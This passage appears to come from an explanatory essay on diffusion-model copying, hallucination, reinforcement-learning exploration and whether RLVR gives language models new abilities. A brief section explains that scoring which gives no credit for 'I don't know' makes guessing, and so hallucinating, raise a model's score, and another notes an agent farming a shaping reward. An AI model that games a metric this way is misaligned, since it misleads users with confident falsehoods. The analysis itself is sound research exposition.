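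Changing the objective can also reduce copying. Shah and colleagues observed that the high-noise stages of generation determine an image's overall structure, while the low-noise stages add details. For the high-noise stages, they gave the network only one fixed noisy version of each training image, so it had less information about the originals to memorise. This significantly reduced copying without lowering image quality, even in a test with only 300 faces.

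### Does the argument apply to language models?

Part of the argument also applies to language models that predict the next word. Suppose the training text consists of two equally common sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug". A model that minimises its loss exactly will follow the first "the" with "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. After "the cat sat on the", it will always write "mat". Without a prompt, it can therefore write only the two training sentences.

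A model that uses only the last three words can't tell the two sentences apart after "sat on the". It gives "mat" and "rug" equal probabilities, so it can also write "the cat sat on the rug". As in the image networks, restricting the model to nearby context raises its training loss and allows new combinations.

The argument fails when a user supplies a new beginning. The phrase "the bird sat on the" never occurs in the training text, so the training loss doesn't determine how a model should continue it. A model can fit both training sentences perfectly and still write something new here. In contrast, a diffusion model's loss sets a best output for every possible input, because random noise can turn a training image into any of them. A language model is more like the networks that learned modular addition, which fitted all their training pairs and also answered new ones correctly.

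Diffusion models for text are closer to the image case. Favero and colleagues trained one on up to 1,024 short passages from Wikipedia. Its predictions for unseen text improved at first, and it later began to copy its training passages, after a delay proportional to the number of passages.

### Is hallucination the price of creativity?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents a strong version of a popular view, that the same mechanisms let models write original text and cause them to hallucinate. If so, any creative model would sometimes hallucinate.

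*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of models that make no errors. One always answers "I don't know", another repeats passages from error-free training text, and the third matches the population distribution of valid text exactly. The first two are not creative, but the third would write new text without hallucinating, so novelty doesn't require falsehood.

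But matching the distribution exactly would take far too much data. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a yes/no test in which a model has to judge whether statements are valid, and half of them are. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on this test, if its probabilities are well calibrated and there are many more possible false statements than true ones.

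Facts without a pattern are especially hard to check in this way. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors arise even when the training text is completely accurate and training works as intended. A false birthday is new text, but it moves the model's output further from the population of true statements.

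Later training can make hallucination worse. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so hallucinating improves its score on the measured objective.

Theoretical work has found a trade-off, but it concerns variety rather than novelty. In a game introduced by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, an algorithm receives examples from an unknown language and must produce new, valid ones. They proved that an algorithm can eventually do this without errors for every countable list of candidate languages. However, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that their algorithm gives up variety to stay valid.

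For example, suppose each candidate language consists of all the multiples of 2, 4, 8, 16 or some higher power of 2, and the examples so far are 16, 32 and 48. The number 64 is new and certain to be valid, because it is a multiple of 16. The number 20 is valid only if the language is the multiples of 2 or 4. An algorithm that generates only multiples of 16 makes no mistakes, but if the language is the multiples of 2, the algorithm covers just an eighth of the valid numbers.

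*Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures how much of a language an algorithm covers, and notes that existing methods could end up covering a share of zero. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) also centers on how much breadth an error-free algorithm can keep. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages, an algorithm must make errors at a certain rate to reach a given breadth. It leaves open when making more errors lets an algorithm gain more breadth.

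Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested the popular view more directly. They applied three methods of reducing hallucination to models with between one billion and 70 billion weights, and measured how varied or unusual their programs and stories became. They expected all three methods to reduce creativity, but only one did:

- Asking a model to check its draft with a series of questions usually increased variety, by up to about 12.5% in programming and 8% in stories.
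- Subtracting the predictions of an earlier layer from those of the final layer usually reduced variety, by up to about 8% in stories.
- Giving the model relevant documents had little effect in programming, the only task where they tried it.

These measures capture difference more than quality. The programming score counts techniques that human solutions did not use, even if the program fails. Banerjee and colleagues measured correctness separately and found that the three methods had little effect on it. Self-checking increased variety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reducing hallucination always reduces creativity.

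## When does a reinforcement learner have to explore?

Language models and image generators learn from examples supplied to them, while a reinforcement learning agent produces its own examples by acting. If it never makes a good move, its training data may not contain one. Reinforcement learning is therefore where a network is most likely to need varied outputs to gain a new ability.

### Why an untried action gets no reinforcement

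Policy-gradient methods treat the agent's expected reward as a function of its network's weights and move the weights uphill. Murphy derives the slope in a few steps, where ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights:

1. The expected reward J is the sum, over every course of action, of its probability p times its reward R: J = Σ pR.
2. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ R∇p.
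3. The slope of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p/p. Replacing ∇p with p∇log p gives ∇J = Σ pR∇log p, which is the average E[R∇log p].
4. The probability p combines the policy's probabilities, π, with the chances of how the environment responds. The weights affect only π, so the slope is E[R∇log π], with log π added up over the actions taken.

The agent can estimate the result by acting, without knowing how the environment works, because the result is an average over the agent's own behaviour. The agent then makes each action it took more probable in proportion to the reward that followed. Actions it did not take contribute nothing to the estimate.

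In the earlier example, action A earns 1 and action B earns 5. If a single weight θ sets the probability p of choosing B, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), then choosing B gives a slope estimate of 5(1 − p) and choosing A gives −p. At p = 0.1 these are 4.5 and −0.1, and their average, weighted by how often each action occurs, is 0.36. In general this average is 4p(1 − p), which falls to about 0.04 at p = 0.01 and to zero at p = 0. Even the exact slope is therefore close to zero when the policy almost never chooses B. An agent that happens to choose A every time makes B less likely with each update, although B earns five times as much.

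However, engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the reward the agent expected. With a baseline of 2, choosing A gives (1 − 2) × (−p) = +p, which makes B more probable before the agent has tried it. Rewards below the baseline can therefore push an agent towards untried actions, but they don't indicate which of those actions are good.

### Twenty correct choices in a row

Suppose an agent must make 20 left-or-right choices and earns a reward of 1 only if all 20 are correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. After a million attempts, it still has a 39% chance of never having succeeded.

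Every failed attempt has R = 0, so without a baseline the update is exactly zero, and the agent's weights don't change until the first success. In the sparse parity experiments, accuracy also stayed flat for a long time, but each batch of examples moved the weights slightly towards the solution on average.

The wait depends heavily on how good the agent is to begin with:

| Chance of getting each choice right | Attempts per success, on average |
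|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.6 | 27,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,250 |
| 0.8 | 87 |
| 0.9 | 8 |

An agent that starts at 0.9 will soon earn a reward by following its existing policy, so it needs no special method of exploring. This is why what a language model can do before reinforcement learning begins matters so much.

The agent has to try the right sequence, but it doesn't have to do so at random. A program that tried every sequence in order would need about 524,000 attempts on average, half as many as random play, because it would never repeat a failure. If somebody recorded one correct sequence, a network trained to predict the recording would get a useful gradient for all 20 choices from its first example. So someone or something has to find the solution, but it doesn't have to be the network being trained.

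### Ways to make an agent explore

A greedy agent always takes the action that it currently estimates to be best. Suppose slot machine A always pays 1, while slot machine B pays 5 half the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2.5. If a greedy agent tries each once and B pays nothing, it will play A forever.

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent takes the action it currently estimates to be best with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. With two machines and ε = 0.1, it plays the machine it estimates to be worse 5% of the time, so it soon learns that B is better.

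This works poorly when the agent needs to take many unusual actions in a row. With the same settings, the chance of ten worse-looking choices in a row is about one in ten trillion. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) simulated an agent that walked straight down an open grid when it followed its greedy policy. Even when half of its decisions were random, it hardly ever left a narrow band around its usual path, because random steps tend to cancel out. To address this, they made the agent repeat each random action for a random length of time, which improved exploration on a wide range of tasks.

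Epsilon-greedy choice changes which actions the agent takes but not how they are rewarded. Whether it affects the final policy depends on the training method. As Murphy explains, some methods learn the best policy from data that a different policy produced. Others learn the best policy among those that act at random a fixed share of the time, so engineers gradually reduce ε.

An entropy bonus changes the objective. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions, and the bonus adds a multiple of it to the expected reward. For two actions with rewards of 1 and 2 and a multiple of 1, the combined objective is highest when the agent takes the better action only 73% of the time. Its expected reward is then 1.73, below the maximum of 2. With a multiple of 0.1, the better action's share rises to over 99.99%.

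The exploration bonus described in the first section, also called a novelty bonus, changes the objective too, but the change can fade with repeated visits. For example, a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a place falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the ten-thousandth.

Some added rewards can guide an agent's learning without changing which policy is best. In Murphy's example of one that does change it, a football-playing agent earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Engineers can prevent this by rating every situation and basing the extra reward only on the change in rating. The agent then gains reward when it reaches the ball and loses the same amount when it moves away, so going back and forth earns nothing extra.

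Agents also explore a little before any training. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) shows that a network with random weights tends to move in nearly straight lines, because it chooses similar actions in nearby positions. In a simulated space with a barrier and one narrow gap, these straight paths often missed the gap. Drawing new random weights at every step made the agent wander, so it got through, but slowly. Moving straight at first and wandering later worked better than either alone. The network's structure and starting weights produced this behaviour without any exploration bonus.

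### Deceptive mazes

The best-known evidence for rewarding novelty comes from mazes. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if pursuing a higher score leads the search away from the solution. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them further in, which looks like a step backwards. They call such intermediate steps stepping stones, and argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often don't resemble it.

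In their maze task, a small neural network steers a robot that can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program scores a population of networks, copies the high-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. Goal-directed search scores each robot by its final straight-line distance from the goal, with shorter distances scoring better. A robot in a dead end next to the goal therefore scores better than one halfway along the correct route.

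In novelty search, introduced in the first section, the score is instead

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x is the place where the robot stopped and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots have stopped, in the current population or in an archive of earlier discoveries. If the three nearest are 4, 6 and 8 units away, the score is 6. Once robots have filled a dead end, stopping there earns almost nothing, and the search has to move on.

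Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, repeated the comparison with two harder mazes. They also tested their own method, surprise search, which predicts where the next generation of robots will stop by extending the movement of the last two generations, and rewards robots that stop somewhere else. Each run had 250 networks and up to 1,000 generations. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100.

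| What the score rewards | Very hard maze | Hardest maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping close to the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping somewhere new | 85 | 48 |
| Stopping somewhere unexpected | 99 | 67 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 0 | 0 |

The last row bears on the claim that novelty needs deviation, because all four methods changed the networks at random, so the unsuccessful ones did not fail for lack of random variation. Goal-directed search kept the wrong variants, and random scoring did not favor any kind of variant. In a slightly easier maze, goal-directed search got close to the goal almost immediately, then stopped improving because it was in a dead end and the way out led through low-scoring areas.

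Another example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by picking the ones they like. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* recounts that users arrived at a picture of a skull in 74 generations without planning to. When researchers made the skull the target and ran the same evolutionary algorithm automatically, 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it. But the users could recognise a promising picture, so they were doing more than producing variety. In the mazes, too, novelty search found solutions three to four times faster when a person picked out promising robots.

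These results are weaker evidence against pursuing an objective than they may seem. The designers wanted the robot to reach the goal, and straight-line distance was only a rough measure of progress. If they had measured distance along the corridors instead, a robot in a dead end would have scored worse than one on the correct route, and the measure would no longer have been deceptive. Lehman and Stanley reply that for ambitious goals, nobody knows the route in advance.

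Goal-directed search also does reasonably well when a problem is less deceptive. It solved the easiest of the four mazes in 71 of 100 runs. Gravina and colleagues generated 60 mazes automatically and ran each method 50 times per maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than goal-directed search in 40% of the mazes and less often in 15%, and the two tied in the rest.

### Hard games

The same problem occurs in deep reinforcement learning, where researchers often test agents on a set of 57 Atari video games. In a few of them, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, a player must make a long series of precise moves before earning any points. Dabney and colleagues list these two among the games researchers classify as hard to explore. Progress on such games came largely from specialised methods, including bonuses for unfamiliar images and for situations the agent failed to predict.

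Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It learned how much to explore in each game by treating the choice as another slot-machine problem. According to Murphy, Agent57 needed 80 billion frames to do this, or about 42 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

Bonuses do not always help, however. Dabney and colleagues cite a comparison in which several of these methods did much worse than epsilon-greedy choice outside the hard games. They also note that many successes of deep reinforcement learning, from Atari games to cooling data centres, relied on simple random exploration. In most of these games, ordinary play scores some points early on, and the agent can improve from there.

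### When the environment supplies the variety

A greedy agent may also meet enough variety without seeking it. For example, a courier might believe that the main road takes 20 minutes and the back road 30, when the back road takes 15. A greedy courier would keep taking the main road, but if roadworks close it for a day, the courier has to take the back road and learns that it is faster.

Variety in the situations an agent faces can have a similar effect. Suppose a medical program estimates that one drug works better for younger patients and another for older ones. If it always chooses the drug that looks better for each patient, it will still prescribe both and keep learning about each. But if one drug looked better for everybody, the program would prescribe only that one and could fail to learn that the other was better.

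### Exploring because it pays

Exploration can also be the best way to earn reward. Suppose machine A always pays 1. Machine B pays 3 every time with a probability of 1/4, and otherwise never pays, but the agent doesn't know which. For a single play, A is better, because B pays only 0.75 on average. Over ten plays, always choosing A earns 10. An agent that tries B once and then keeps whichever machine is better earns

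¼ × 30 + ¾ × 9 = 14.25

on average. The higher total comes from the ordinary reward alone. This argument needs machine B to stay the same from one play to the next, and it needs an agent that can remember what happened. The agent's objective also has to count the later plays.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether a network would learn to explore under these conditions. They retrained a small open language model, Llama 3.2, to estimate the reward of each action from a record of recent actions and results. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate, with no exploration bonus or added randomness. One task had three slot machines with unknown odds, which stayed fixed for 30 plays on average before changing. The other was a grid with hidden holes, where the agent earned more for reaching the goal quickly.

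On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with full knowledge of the odds, the agent scored 0.70 on the slot machines. Epsilon-greedy choice scored 0.50. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible payout for each machine and plays the highest, scored 0.61. Rentschler and Roberts then removed the conditions one at a time:

| Set-up | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
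| New odds or new grid after every round | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory cut from 1,024 tokens to 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory cut to 32 tokens | −0.05 | not tested |
| Training counts only the current round | little change | 0.41 |

The last row surprised them, because an agent that ignores later rounds has no reason to gather information for those rounds. They suggest, but have not proved, that the network's estimates vary with the details of its record, so an uncertain action sometimes gets the highest estimate, much as in Thompson sampling.

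The scores also measure exploration only indirectly. An agent without memory can't use what it finds out, so it would score badly even if it explored. The agent's choices are better evidence, because they varied at first and became more consistent as it gained experience. On the grid, it gradually visited places further from the start, though in some trials it never found the goal or kept walking into walls.

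The main limitation is that Rentschler and Roberts trained the network on records of uniformly random actions and filled its memory with more random play before each test. The network therefore never had to discover a good action by itself. The experiment shows that an agent that picks the best-looking action can explore without a bonus, but not that it could have learned to do so from its own narrow behaviour.

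Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, get exploration from a different objective. They score a policy on the best result of M tries instead of the average result. In their simplest example, one of two machines pays 1 and the other nothing, and the first is the one that pays with a probability of 0.75. If the policy chooses the first machine with probability p, its score is

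J(p) = 0.75 × (1 − (1 − p)^M) + 0.25 × (1 − p^M)

With one try, the score is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is greedy. The best p falls to 0.75 with two tries and about 0.57 with five, because repeating the same choice can't improve the best result. If the agent knows which machine pays, the greedy policy is best for any number of tries.

Nishimori and colleagues turned this into a training method that uses the network's own reward estimates instead of actually replaying the situation. On a set of simplified Atari games, it outperformed a standard method with an entropy bonus and kept the policy more varied. The best setting was equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 tries. On Craftax, a larger survival game, it did about as well as a carefully tuned entropy bonus.

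This method needs no bonus, but it replaces the usual objective of average reward. The randomness in the slot-machine example also comes from a restriction, because the policy makes each try independently of the others. With two tries, the best random policy scores 0.81. An agent with memory of its first try could play one machine and then the other, and would always score 1.

### When exploration is necessary

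An agent has to depart from the actions that currently look best when all of the following are true:

- Its current policy has almost no chance of reaching the rewarded behaviour.
- The rewards along the way are absent, as in the 20-choice task, or misleading, as in the mazes.
- Nothing else supplies the missing experience, such as a recorded solution, another agent's data or a change in the environment.

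Under these conditions, an agent has to vary its behaviour to gain the new ability, although it can do so systematically instead of randomly. This means departing from its current best guess, which is different from departing from its training objective. In the ten-play example, an agent that never tried machine B would do worse on its objective.

Maximizing the objective requires exploration when the agent will face the same situation again, can remember what it learned, and earns reward for the later attempts. Even then, training may fail to produce it. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language-model agents on slot-machine tasks and found that they performed well overall but became short-sighted, choosing whichever option had looked best so far. The paper attributes this partly to the training data, in which examples of useful exploration were rare and far outnumbered by examples of exploitation.

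## Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

Language models usually begin reinforcement learning with a fair chance of earning some reward, because pretraining has already taught them a lot. This makes it hard to tell whether reinforcement learning gives them new abilities or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do.

### How RLVR works

The debate is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which developers use to make models better at mathematics and programming. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code on test cases. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the training objective is the expected reward over the answers the model samples.

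A common version is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, r.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − r̄) / σ, where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards.
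4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If one answer in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38.

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
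|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most often on the hardest problems, which most require the model to learn something new.

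If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success, and so gives the model something to learn from, with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 4% when p is 0.5%, and about 25% when p is 3.5%.

### What many attempts reveal

A model's score with one attempt per problem can't separate a new ability from better reliability. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is

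pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With four answers, one of them correct, the estimate for pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Training can raise the score at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

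| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

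With so many attempts, a model could also reach the right number by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had written at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already reach, and that it leaves some solutions out of reach. Distillation from a stronger model did add new ways of reasoning.

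Training with meaningless rewards also suggests that some gains come from abilities the model already had. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers at random, regardless of whether they were right. Training this way on only 100 mathematics problems still raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math, a model already strong in mathematics. The same training lowered OLMo 3's score on school-level mathematics from 86% to about 32%. Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards on a narrow set of problems strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, which helps only if it tends to be right.

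### Borrowing a few of the trained model's words

If RLVR only made likely answers more likely, it should be possible to get the same improvement without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a method that raises the probability of every complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up with 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02.

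On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this raised the score of Qwen3-4B from 71% to 73%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84%. On problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the method gave no consistent improvement. It can only approximate the sharpened probabilities, and it made long answers more likely to get stuck in repetition. Still, the results suggest that RLVR does more than exaggerate the base model's existing preferences among answers.

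Zhang and colleagues then let the trained model change a small part of what the base model wrote. At every position, they compared the two models' most probable next tokens. Where these differed, they used the trained model's token, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. They tested this and several simpler changes on 120 AIME problems:

| Method | Correct with one attempt |
|---|---|
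| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at certain points | 4.5% |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. "Alright", the trained model's usual opening word, recovered 35% by itself. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made the base model worse, even though the trained model often used the word when checking its work. The benefit therefore seems to depend on choosing the right token at the right point.

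Four percent is about 250 tokens in an average answer, and each one influences everything written after it. Answers with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's. The experiment shows that the base model can continue a good line of reasoning once certain tokens are chosen for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether the trained model can reason in ways that the base model can't.

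### Combining skills the model already has

The best evidence for new abilities comes from problems that combine familiar skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a Llama model with eight billion weights to apply 25 simple functions to strings of text. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "aab" becomes "ab", and another puts each letter in quotation marks. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model had to remember what each one did.

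The researchers then gave the model further training, with the definitions hidden, and tested it on combinations of functions that this further training had left out:

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

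After reinforcement learning on problems that combined at most two functions, the model's accuracy on four-function problems rose from 1% to about 15%. Before this training, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, whereas the gains in Yue and colleagues' experiments disappeared with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this kind of gain because they used problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, so training did little to encourage new skills.

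The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on combinations of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only in a model that had already learned the basic skills for Countdown.

This new ability still grew out of occasional successes. The starting model could already solve many two-function problems if it had enough attempts, so the groups of sampled answers sometimes contained a correct one. Reinforcement learning made these successes common, and the trained model could also solve longer combinations. Training the model to imitate correct solutions worked much less well. Unlike imitation, GRPO also makes wrong answers less probable, but the experiment doesn't show that this is why it worked better.

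### When practising single steps is enough

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training models on single steps gave them new multi-step abilities. The tasks used unfamiliar systems of algebra, such as adding numbers written in a cipher. They trained several models only on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least an eighth of the time afterward.

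Wang and colleagues explain this by multiplying probabilities. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% makes that probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, about 70 times as high.

But a model that fails a problem 128 times may still have a small chance of solving it. A model that succeeds in 0.24% of attempts would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, but would have a 91% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Zero successes in 128 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of these problems, but only very rarely.

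This result can be reconciled with Yuan and colleagues' finding that practising single functions hardly helps with combinations. Improving single steps helps with combinations only if a model already knows how to put the steps together. After practising single functions, Yuan and colleagues' model got them right about 90% of the time. If it had also known how to combine them, it should have solved about 0.9³ ≈ 73% of three-function problems, but it often ignored the combination, and its accuracy stayed near zero.

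Other experiments suggest that models often don't gain new abilities from reinforcement learning. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but models usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills may not be enough for models to combine them, whereas training on combined tasks improved the separate skills as well.

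In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied a similar question by controlling which strategies a small model had learned before reinforcement learning. The model solved arithmetic problems with disguised numbers. In some problems, it had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result.

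Models taught only one of two strategies levelled off at about 50% or 60% on harder problems. A model taught both chose between them at random until reinforcement learning taught it when to use each, which allowed it to reach at least 95%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a completely new strategy appear. They treat chaining more steps together as an improvement to an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill.

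So part of the disagreement is about the word "new". Under the definition of an emergent ability used here, the ability can be made from familiar parts. A model that went from solving almost no four-function problems to solving 15% of them has therefore gained an ability, even if each function was familiar.

### Learning to search in several steps

Reinforcement learning might have more scope to produce new abilities in tasks that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a search tool to a model with seven billion weights. Some questions needed two linked searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model had to search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality.

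The researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning and another by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 problems. They then counted how many of 100 chained questions each model could answer at least once in 64 attempts:

| Model | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 81 |
| Before further training | 77 |
| After imitation | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues interpret this as an expansion of what the model could do, but the difference between 81 and 77 is small. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that the original model had failed, and failed one that the original had solved. If the training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training left out, the model gained three and lost three. The original model could also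 have failed a question 64 times while having a more than 4% chance of solving it on each attempt.

The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. Of the ten questions that only one of the two models solved, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. With a single attempt per question, however, the original model scored slightly higher than the one trained by reinforcement learning (36% compared with 34%).

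Zhai and colleagues also added a bonus for finding sets of documents that had not yet appeared in the current batch. This version gained four questions and lost three, so rewarding unfamiliar behaviour did not help. They think ordinary reinforcement learning improved results by shifting the model towards search strategies that the original model already used, particularly those that led to better reasoning about the documents it found.

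### Help with problems that the model never solves

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, a teacher can supply a solution. Cai and colleagues began each round of training by testing which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts. They picked ten that it rarely solved and ten that it never solved, and trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to all twenty. Then they used ordinary GRPO on a wider set of problems. They repeated this process twice, with new selections each time.

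The new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the new method did worse than ordinary RLVR on some benchmarks. It solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but it also failed on some that they had solved, so the total number unsolved fell only to 350.

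This is good evidence that training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions, like the recorded solution in the earlier 20-choice task, contained information that the model's own attempts lacked.

### Coverage

Coverage is how much probability a base model already gives to good answers. In 2025, Fan Chen, Dylan Foster and colleagues proposed that pretraining makes later training possible mainly by providing coverage, and that average prediction error is often a poor guide to it. They called this the coverage principle.

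For example, suppose one base model gives the correct answer to each of two problems a probability of 0.01, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.0002. Their average loss on those answers is the same, about 4.6, because both pairs of probabilities multiply to 0.0001. But in 256 attempts, the first model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the second almost certainly solves one and has only a 5% chance of solving the other. So a base model can have a low average loss even if RLVR will almost never find a success on one of the problems.

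Many versions of RLVR also include a penalty for moving away from the base model. Clay and colleagues write the resulting objective as

E[r/c] − KL(new policy ‖ base model)

where KL measures how different the two sets of probabilities are, and c sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(r/c)

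With c = 0.1, a right answer's odds increase by a factor of about 22,000. A right answer that starts with a probability of 0.5% ends at about 99%, but one that starts at one in a billion reaches only 0.002%. An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however much reward it would earn. This penalty is an added term in the sense used here, and it limits new behaviour. Some of the experiments, including those by Wang and colleagues, left it out of the objective.

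### Partial credit

Clay and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by changing how often a model produced a chosen behaviour before reinforcement learning. One task was to write a particular film quotation, and another was to solve a single AIME problem. They compared an all-or-nothing reward with one that gave partial credit.

For the quotation, the partial reward depended on how many letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's text. On this measure, "cat" scores 0.75 as an attempt at "cart", because one of four letters is missing. For the mathematics problem, another language model gave credit for five steps in a valid solution. Partial credit can give the eight answers different rewards even when all of them are wrong, and their advantages are then not all zero.

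| Model and task | Success rate before | After all-or-nothing reward | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
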